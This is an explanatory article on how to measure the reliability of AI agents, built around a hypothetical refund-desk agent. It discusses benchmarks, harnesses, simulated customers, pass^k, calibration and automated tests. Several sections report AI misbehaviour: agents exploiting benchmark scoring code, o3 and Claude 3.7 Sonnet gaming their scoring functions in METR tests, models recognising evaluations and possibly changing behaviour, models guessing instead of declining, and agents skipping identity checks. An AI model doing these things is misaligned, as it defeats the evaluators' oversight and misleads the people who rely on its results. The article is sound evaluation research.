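*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an extreme case of misleading scores. In an audit published in April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that exploits weaknesses in the software that runs and scores benchmarks. The agent solved no tasks but scored 100%, or very close to it, on six of the eight benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests computer use. The researchers blame a general failure to isolate the scoring process from the agent.

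The audit proves that someone could fake these scores, but not that the published ones are fake. The Berkeley agent's only purpose was to exploit the benchmarks, but ordinary models sometimes do this without being asked. Buntz cites 2025 tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed their scoring. On certain tasks where the model could see the scoring function, it did so in up to 100% of runs. Kirgis and colleagues list milder shortcuts, such as finding the answer in an online post or in a later version of the code that the agent was supposed to fix.

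How much this matters depends on the agent's tools. A coding agent with a command line and internet access has many ways to reach an answer or a scoring program. The refund agent can only look up orders, send messages and issue refunds, so its owner can fairly easily keep the scoring program out of its reach.

### The harness and the average

An agent can also score too low because of the software around it. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and others in which supplying a missing tool raised performance by over 10%. A buyer who sees only the score would attribute these failures to the model.

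*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) measured how the harness affects performance on work that companies need done, by running 94 tasks from seven companies through commercial agent products. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, as it does the model, but 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 54.91 in GitHub Copilot and 39.47 in Claude Code. A model chosen for its score in one product can therefore score 11 to 15 points lower in another.

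Smaller gaps in these results could be due to chance. The paper gives the top score as 64.41 plus or minus 1.83 at 95% confidence, but 1.83 is the standard deviation of three runs. With so few runs, the 95% interval is closer to plus or minus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 61.85 in Cursor and 61.31 in GitHub Copilot, gaps too small to establish that Claude Code is better than either.

The type of work made an even bigger difference. Across the 14 combinations of model and product, the average score was 62.0 for technology research and 30.0 for human resources. The overall score gives all six types of work equal weight, and few companies have that mix. Based on the scores for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, a company whose tasks were 90% procurement and 10% hiring could expect an average score of about 79, while one with the opposite mix could expect about 41.

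Weighting tasks by the cost of having people do them can reverse a ranking. Codex with Opus 4.6 outscored Claude Code with Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 53.45 to 50.78, but Codex's work was worth slightly less by the paper's estimate, at $86,000 to $129,000 compared with $89,000 to $133,000 for Claude Code.

These scores also can't be read as success rates, because many tasks give partial credit. In one of the hiring tasks, the agent reads 24 CVs and picks six candidates, and its score depends on how much its picks overlap with the people the company chose to interview. If the company also chose six, picking at random would earn an average of 25. The best score across all the hiring tasks was 38.91. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a poor shortlist, since another competent recruiter might not pick the same people as the company either. To turn such scores into a failure rate, someone has to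 decide how good a shortlist must be to count as a success.

### The operational profile

To account for the mix of requests a system will receive, software engineers write an operational profile, which lists the types of requests, the conditions under which they arrive, and how often each occurs. Multiplying each type's share of requests by the agent's failure rate on that type, then adding the results, gives the failure rate users will experience. Testers can draw requests at random from real traffic so that each type appears in proportion, or they can test rare types more heavily and then weight the results by each type's real share.

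*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) compares two purposes of testing to driving lessons and a driving exam. An instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres that the learner gets wrong, while an examiner tries to see how the learner drives in ordinary road conditions. Benchmarks made up of difficult tasks are closer to lessons. They help find faults, but the number of faults found is a poor measure of reliability. Large systems contain faults that each cause one failure every 5,000 years, and Zhao calculates that removing 100 of these prevents only a tenth as many failures as removing a single fault that causes one every five years.

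One of Zhao's examples is an agent that answers billing questions. The company will accept the agent only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice, a disclosure of private data or a false report that the case is resolved. A test of 119 conversations is enough if the company draws them at random from the operational profile and none end in a serious failure. A clean result on 119 hard tasks that a researcher picked would be encouraging, but the company couldn't use the same calculation to estimate the failure rate for its own customers.

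The assumed mix of questions can greatly change a reliability estimate. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the share of each. The paper used public benchmarks in place of real usage data and warns that this substitution doesn't suit real deployments.

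A company with an existing support desk can take the profile from its own records. Fin does something similar when it replays past conversations through a new version of its agent. Much of the criticism of public benchmarks doesn't apply to in-house ones like these, because the requests come from the company's own customers, the harness is the one it will deploy, and the answers are unlikely to be on the internet.

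Building a good benchmark takes effort. Lu and colleagues spent about a month with each company, meeting at least weekly. One partner said it needed to convert Word documents into a structured data format, but the job turned out to involve working out the phases of a clinical trial, the rules that trigger each patient visit, the matching form fields and the constraints among them. Several companies raised their standards during the project as agents improved. In a survey of 27 companies that make AI products, about a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating those products, and 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved their product.

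A set of realistic tasks can still lack an operational profile, meaning a record of how often each kind of task occurs in real use. The AlphaEval companies and researchers negotiated which parts of a workflow to turn into tasks, and did not sample them in proportion to their frequency. To estimate a failure rate from such tasks, a company has to supply those proportions itself.

Logs can also miss rare types of request. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) proposes giving each type of request a range of possible shares, which narrows as the log grows, and carrying that uncertainty into the final reliability claim. The uncertainty makes little difference for common requests, but for rare ones it can determine whether the agent meets the reliability limit. Suppose that none of the refund desk's 10,000 requests last month was of a particular type. By the rule of three, that type could still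 make up to 3 in 10,000 future requests. If the agent exposed another customer's data every time it received one, those requests alone could cause three times as many exposures as the limit allows.

The log also records how people used the old service. Customers who discover that an agent answers at midnight, or gives in when they insist, may start sending requests that clerks never received. The owner therefore has to keep updating the profile after release.

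### Simulated customers

A log can supply a customer's first message, but the customer's next message depends on how the agent replies. If a new version of the agent asks a different question, the recorded answer no longer fits. Benchmarks such as τ-bench therefore have a language model play the customer, and companies such as Sierra do the same in their own tests.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models stand in for customers by recruiting 451 people to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models in the customer's role, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The models were easier customers because they were politer, and some gave far more detail in each message. Very short messages made up 29% of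 what people wrote but only 1% of what GPT-4o wrote. In a small experiment, instructing one model to behave more like the human participants made it resemble them more in some respects but less overall.

The human participants also disagreed with the benchmark's grader. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. This is a reason to doubt the grader, but customers aren't always reliable judges either, since someone who receives a refund that the policy forbids may be satisfied with the result.

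Results vary with who plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer, and the success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people from four countries attempt 18 of those tasks with the agent. Among participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated customers also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An agent can therefore meet a failure limit on average but fail too often for some users, and an operational profile that lists only types of request would not show this.

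Simulation sometimes underestimates the agent's success rate. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed all five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. Some of that improvement is probably chance, since the researchers chose those tasks because every run had failed. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, however, the rate with people was only 39.0%. Both studies used recruits playing a role, and customers with their own money at stake may behave differently. The practical approach is to run most tests with simulated customers and repeat a smaller set with people, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.

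### Models that recognise a test

A test could match real work closely and still mislead if the agent can tell the two apart and behaves differently as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like between 76% of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 89% (Claude Opus 4.6), compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model tested did best in each of the three commercial families, and companies have released stronger models since.

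Some of this success may come from easy cues, since the evaluations included many short quiz questions, while coding sessions made up much of the real use. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. GPT-5.4 almost always classified certain benchmark transcripts as evaluations when asked where they came from, but as practical work when asked what motivated them.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one during a task. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined a model's internal representations for signs that it recognised an evaluation. Anthropic found these signs in about 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

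Recognising a test may also change how a model behaves. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's safety-related behaviour changed when researchers strengthened or suppressed its internal signals of being tested. The effect on ordinary work is much less clear. A refund agent might check identities more carefully in a test, or less carefully because the customers are obviously invented, and neither paper measures such effects. Given the limits set for the refund agent, even a small change would matter. If it skipped one identity check in 5,000 in real use and none in tests, the owner could run 30,000 tests without a failure and still deploy an agent that breaks the limit on exposures.

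Teams can reduce the problem by building tests from real requests, with realistic names, records and tool responses. They can also ask the model to sort their test transcripts from live ones, as Li and colleagues did. If the model answers honestly and can't tell them apart even when asked, it is unlikely to do so during a task. Comparing failure rates in the test with those in live traffic would be a direct check.

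### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmark progress can still be real despite these problems. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses freelance projects that clients paid for. It measures how often evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

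A sixteenfold rise in just over a year is strong evidence that agents have become much better at paid work, and errors in an answer key would be unlikely to explain it. But the rise doesn't show that agents do this work reliably. At 41.3%, the agent's work still falls short of the professional's on nearly six projects in ten. A client can't tell from the score which projects those are, so someone still has to check every one.

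Benchmarks are also cheap to run, which helps a company that is choosing among ten agents and can't run 30,000 tests on each. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft guidance AI 800-2 in January 2026, describes automated benchmarks as a common instrument that may be particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short, but that cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. The draft covers how to define the aim, choose and run a benchmark, and analyse and report the results. For the refund agent, a benchmark with a sound answer key could rule out candidates that often get simple refunds wrong, leaving two or three for the expensive tests.

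A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), offers a method for designing those tests around an organisation's own goals. Its four stages end in a customised set of tests, each producing data on something the organisation wants to measure. The owner of the refund agent would still have to supply the limits on failure and the operational profile.

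## Repeated and altered runs of the same task

Most benchmarks run each task only once, so they can't show whether an agent would get the same result again, or whether the result depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a request. Rabanser and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to measure both. The final version of their paper, from June 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

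Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with verified answers. It attempted every task five times with the same instructions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where possible. Any remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding in parallel computation.

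GPT-4o then wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" In other runs, the harness injected tool failures with probability 0.2, or changed the format of the tools and their results, for example from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the run's record for rule violations.

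Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, lists the scores. In the table below, p is the share of a task's runs that succeed.

| Measure | How the score is calculated | Range for the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks | 0.55–0.87 |
| Fault robustness | accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
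| Format robustness | accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | accuracy on paraphrases ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
| Compliance | share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |

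In late November 2026 the tracker still covered the same 15 agents. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April or May, so the tracker's findings may not hold for the models released in the autumn.

### Consistency and pass^k

If the refund agent gets a request right in four of five runs, p is 0.8 and its outcome consistency on that request is 0.36. The score is 1 when all runs end the same way and 0 when half succeed and half fail. An error in the preprint gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, and the June version corrects that error.

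The corrected score is based on the five runs that took place, so it slightly overrates an erratic agent. An agent with a 50% chance of success each time it runs a task should score 0, but it would score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all come out the same by luck.

A related measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.8, pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The probability of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.2^5, which is over 0.999. The probability of at least one success is relevant to a programmer who can run an agent until the code passes its tests. A refund desk that gets the same request from five customers needs pass^5, because it has to handle all five correctly and can't take back wrong payments.

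*AgentWorld* (2026) estimates pass^k from n runs as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where c is the number of successes. This is the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. For four successes in five runs, it gives a pass^5 of 0, because the only set of five includes the failure. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 0.33 instead. Over many tasks, the counting formula is right on average, while the power formula is too optimistic. If the true success rate were 0.8 on every task, the power formula would give an average of 0.48 with five runs per task, compared with a true pass^5 of 0.33.

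Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass^5 of 0.80 if it always fails on the same fifth of the tasks, but only 0.33 if it fails one time in five on every task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those that an agent always, sometimes or never solves. The tasks it sometimes solves are the hardest to manage, because one successful test is weak evidence that the agent will succeed next time.

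Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency remained low and improved little across generations of models. With five runs, a task with mixed results scores either 0.36 or 0.04, so even the tracker's best score of 0.87 means that roughly 14% to 20% of tasks had mixed results. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, and on GAIA the cost of repeating the same task varied widely.

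A consistency score means little without the success rate. The tracker's least accurate agent completes 16.7% of its tasks, yet it scores 0.80 on outcome consistency because it fails most of them every time. An agent that paid five different wrong amounts in five runs would also get a perfect score under this formula.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on 507 business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Each model attempted each task 20 times with a simulated customer, and a program checked the final database for wrong, missing or extra changes. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of the tasks. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on fewer than 1 task in 1,000. Most of its failures are therefore concentrated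 on particular tasks, which helps an owner who can identify those tasks.

Average success rates hid a large difference in reliability between two other models in the study. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of its runs and Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in 57.4%. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded all 20 times on 46.9% of the tasks, and Kimi-K3 on only 17.6%.

Even for a task with 20 clean runs, the zero-failure bound allows a failure rate of up to 14%.

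### Paraphrases, faults and changed formats

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% on the original wording to 72% on paraphrases has a prompt robustness of 0.90. Because this is a ratio of two averages, it can miss changes that cancel out. If the new wording makes the agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the score is a perfect 1.

Paraphrasing the task caused more problems than broken tools or changed formats. Most of the leading models handled paraphrased tasks well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because an airline agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage. An agent searching the whole web may start in the wrong direction and build on the mistake. If they are right, an agent that passes paraphrase tests on a narrow task may still fail them on a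 broader one.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, now includes a similar test in its Decision Index. The test reorders or rewords the options, or negates the question, and checks whether the model's decision holds. A company could test refund decisions the same way, since the correct answer shouldn't depend on the order of two facts in a customer's message.

The high fault robustness scores are weaker evidence than they appear. According to the paper's pseudocode, when the harness injects a fault, it retries the call up to three times before reporting the fault to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so all three fail 10.5% of the time, and only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent. An agent that made ten calls per task would encounter no faults in about 81% of tasks. Even if every reported fault made the agent fail the task, its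 fault robustness would still be about 0.81.

The results on business tasks suggest error handling is far from solved. In Li, Ko and colleagues' analysis, tool errors accounted for an average of 79.9% of failed runs, and 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The category includes failed lookups and actions whose preconditions weren't met, and sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked. These errors differ from a server timeout, which a retry may fix. An owner testing error handling should make sure the errors reach the agent, and should include refusals by the company's own systems as well as outages.

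### Stated confidence

An agent that can tell when it is likely to be wrong can send those cases to a person. Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues group tasks by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, and subtract the result from 1. If the refund agent always states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, it scores 0.80.

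A well-calibrated agent can still give confidence ratings that don't help anyone find its errors. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't tell from the ratings which refunds to check. The discrimination score measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. Random ratings score 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1.

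Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, setting aside low-confidence answers helped most models no more than setting aside random ones, though it helped Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 modestly more. The most accurate agent in Princeton's tracker completes 80.0% of its tasks but scores only 0.54 on discrimination.

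The paper combines both qualities in the Brier score, which here is 1 minus the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). An agent that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% scores 0.84. By the same calculation, only three of the 15 agents score higher than they would by always stating their own average success rate. For the other 12, an owner who knows that average would do better to use it than to take each stated confidence at face value. The stated confidences might still help to rank cases for review if discrimination is well above 0.5.

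The agents rated their confidence after finishing, when a real refund agent would already have sent the money. To use confidence as a check, the owner would have to ask for a rating before the payment and measure how accurate the ratings are at that point.

Models also often answer when they should say they don't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports results from a test of factual knowledge in which models may decline to answer. Of the questions they did not answer correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%, both at maximum effort. In October, Artificial Analysis had reported 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, so frequent guessing isn't inevitable.

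These percentages are shares of the questions a model does not answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and gives false answers to 59% of the rest gives false answers to 5.9% of all questions, close to the 5.5% for a model that answers half correctly and gives false answers to 11% of the rest. The refund agent can look up an order instead of recalling it, so its owner would need to test how often it makes up an answer when the lookup finds nothing.

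### Rule violations

Calibration improved, and the newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, where the judge checked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and exceptions to policy. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium and high. If the refund agent exposed another customer's data in 1 task out of 100 and the judge rated each exposure as medium, its safety score would be 1 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995. This is close to the maximum of 1, even though the exposure rate is 100 times the owner's limit. A medium rating is realistic because the judge's instructions put exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 out of 10, which the paper converts to medium.

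Severe violations also still occur. In the tracker, nine of the 15 agents have an average severity above 0.5, which is worse than medium, although the paper describes most violations as low to moderate. GPT-4o made all of these judgements, and the paper says that using a model as a judge has reliability problems.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but severe failures. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, and it can also hide a low completion rate. One agent completes only 16.7% of its tasks but scores 0.69, while the best agent scores 0.87, so small gains in the score are hard to interpret. Hsu and colleagues use the same measures for financial services but keep them separate, and the organisation sets a minimum for each before testing.

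The study covers only two benchmarks with one harness each, and another harness could produce a different profile. Setting the temperature to zero may also make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

### Whether capability makes these measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measures unless an agent never fails. In an appendix, they compare the claim that reliability will follow from better models to the observation that a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly fair, which is true but of little practical use. They expect agents to keep falling short of perfect scores because researchers write harder benchmarks as models improve.

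For consistency, the objection gets stronger as the average success rate rises. An agent with an average success rate of a has a pass^5 between a^5 and a. At 80% the range is 0.33 to 0.80, so repeated runs add a lot of information, but at 99% it is only 0.95 to 0.99. Similarly, the four most accurate agents in the tracker also have the four highest outcome consistency scores.

High accuracy doesn't determine the other measures in the same way. An agent could succeed on 99% of a benchmark's tasks but fail on a fifth of the paraphrases, or its rare failures could all be data exposures. The most accurate agent in the tracker has a low discrimination score, which suggests that better-performing agents aren't automatically better at recognizing when they fail. The objection is therefore reasonable for an agent with a narrow job, near-perfect accuracy on a representative set of requests and only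 minor possible failures, but few companies have such an agent.

### Many steps and recovery from errors

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and any error ruins the task, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61. To complete 95% of such tasks, it could make only about one error per 1,000 steps.

An agent that can recover from its errors succeeds much more often. If it notices and repairs half of them before they do damage, its success rate over 50 steps rises from 61% to 78%. If it repairs nine in ten, the rate reaches 95%. This is one reason agents can do much longer tasks than their error rate per step would suggest. But an agent can only repair errors that it notices and can still undo.

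Measured recovery rates vary widely. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restarted three versions of GPT-5.6 from 12 points at which an agent had already failed a command-line task. The models could retry, check the current result or hand over to a replacement agent. The researchers tried each option once, picked the one that appeared best and then tested it. It succeeded 1.4% of the time for the weakest model and 8.3% for the strongest. In a separate set of planning tasks, the figure was about 76%. The command-line rates were low partly because the procedure was rigid. More than half of the 864 command-line runs failed because the model didn't follow the required format.

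For the weakest model, separate trials agreed on the best option 85% of the time. All of this agreement came from cases in which all three options failed in both trials and so tied for best. Reporting only the agreement rate would make an agent that almost never recovers look dependable.

In Li, Ko and colleagues' business tasks, a wrong change left in the database was the main error in about 22% of all runs by o3-pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, but in less than 1% of runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Most of the newer models' failures were classed as tool errors. These may be safer if the agent stops and reports the problem, but some runs in this category continued after the error and may also have left bad records. The refund agent's owner should count unfinished requests separately from wrong payments because they have different consequences.

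### Time horizons

METR measures progress on longer tasks with the time horizon. As *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains, researchers record how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success changes with that time, and find the task length at which the chance crosses a threshold, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

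Growth in time horizons has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. METR's figures for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) quoted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's February 2026 estimates were 14.5 hours at 50% and about 1 hour at 80%.

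Even 80% is far below what the refund desk needs. If GPT-5's success rate follows a logistic curve (the usual S-shape) in the logarithm of task length, it would succeed 95% of the time on tasks just under 4 minutes long and 99% of the time on tasks of about 30 seconds. If the task length that models can handle at a given success rate also doubles every 3.6 months, tasks that a leading model completes half the time today would reach 95% in about 19 months and 99% in about 29. That would be rapid progress, but these estimates extend the curve well beyond the success rates for which METR published horizons. Errors unrelated to task length, such as misreading a policy, could keep the success rate from ever reaching those levels.

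The estimates are also imprecise at the top end. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks at the time, and researchers had often guessed how long those tasks would take a person.

Time horizons on software tasks also don't carry over to every kind of work. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on these. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

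The horizon is also a poor guide to performance in customer service, where tasks are much shorter and can be checked automatically. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, but it completed only 32% of Li, Ko and colleagues' business tasks, which take an average of four to nine actions depending on the type of business. It succeeded on 69% of the retail tasks and 8% of the car insurance tasks.

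## Automated test suites and model judges

A team counting failures across 30,000 runs will mostly rely on the automated checks in its own test suite to detect them. Writing these checks takes time that companies don't always set aside. AlphaEval (Lu et al.) surveyed 27 companies and found that 70.4% relied on developers who did the testing as a side task.

### What each kind of check can detect

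| Check | What it examines | A refund error it catches | A refund error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | the output of a piece of code for a fixed input | a discount calculated wrongly | the wrong customer's order |
| Final-state check | the database after the conversation | $60 refunded instead of $40 | a correct refund without an identity check |
| Rule on actions | the order and content of tool calls | a skipped identity check | another customer's address in a message |
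| Model judge with a rubric | the whole conversation | a false statement about the refund policy | varies with the judge and the rubric |

Unit tests, final-state checks and rules on actions cost little to run and normally return the same result each time on the same record, but someone has to write down exactly what counts as right. A final-state check that requires a card refund will fail an agent that gave store credit because the customer preferred it. A rule on actions can confirm that the agent called the identity-check tool before opening an order, but not that the answers came from the customer, so an agent that looked up the answers itself would pass.

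A model judge can assess behavior that is hard to check with a fixed rule, such as whether the agent explained the refund policy correctly. It reads the conversation together with a rubric, a list of criteria, and returns a score or a verdict. Some of its verdicts will be wrong, so the owner has to test the judge as well as the agent.

A suite usually needs several of these checks, since each misses errors that another would catch. Lu and colleagues reviewed more than 90 agent benchmarks and found that most use only one method per task.

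### Blocking a release when results vary

For ordinary software, a failed test blocks the release. This rule doesn't work well for agents, whose results vary between runs. If an agent passes each of 50 scenarios 98% of the time, it passes all 50 in a single round only 36% of the time, so the rule would usually block a good version. Rerunning failed scenarios until they pass is worse, because a scenario that the agent gets right only 70% of the time will pass within three tries 97% of the time.

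The alternative is to compare pass rates. Bhardwaj defines a regression as a drop in pass rate from the old version to the new one that exceeds a margin the team sets in advance. The team runs both versions many times on each scenario and blocks the release if the drop exceeds the margin and is unlikely to be due to chance.

Large drops are easy to detect this way. Bhardwaj gives the hypothetical example of an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, because the provider changed the model without notice. By the standard formula, about 50 runs of each version give a 90% chance of detecting that drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a drop from 93% to 90% takes about 1,480 runs of each. Across a suite of 50 scenarios, a 5% risk on each gives a 92% chance of at least one false alarm, so the team has to set a much stricter threshold for each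 scenario or pool the results.

Some failures should block a release without any comparison. An agent that exposes someone's data in 1 of every 10,000 runs, which is the refund desk's limit, would have only a 3% chance of causing at least one exposure in 300 runs. A single exposure in a 300-run test is therefore a good reason to block the release.

Bhardwaj proposes two ways to reduce the cost. The first is to compare the agents' behaviour, including which tools they call and how many steps they take, as well as whether they pass. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this detected 86% of changes, while pass/fail results detected none. But a change in behaviour isn't necessarily for the worse, so someone still has to find out what it means. The second is to run new checks on recorded conversations, which adds no model costs. This works well for checking last month's traffic against a new rule on actions,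 but it can't show how a version that hasn't yet handled any requests will behave.

A team can also test the suite by breaking the agent on purpose, for example by deleting a sentence from its instructions, disabling a tool or substituting a weaker model. Software engineers call this mutation testing. If the team deletes the instruction to check identities and every test still passes, the suite isn't evidence that the agent checks identities.

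### Coding as the best case

Automated checks should work best on code, since a program can be run and software projects already have large collections of tests. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, uses those tests to grade agents on 500 bug reports and feature requests that the developers of 12 Python projects have since resolved. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It passes if the tests written for the developers' fix now succeed and the tests that already succeeded still do.

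OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping those judged sound. It stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so many valid solutions crashed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

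The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen problems or solutions in training. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, reproduced the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning referred to a parameter that the project had introduced in a later release and the problem description did not mention.

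OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher confirmed faults in 200, and human engineers confirmed faults in 249. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

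OpenAI's first audit looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that were too strict. Tests that are too lenient undermine a reliability claim more, because they count failures as successes. Finding lenient tests requires examining solutions that passed.

### Changes that pass the tests but that maintainers reject

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by five models. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects and were not told who had written the changes. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

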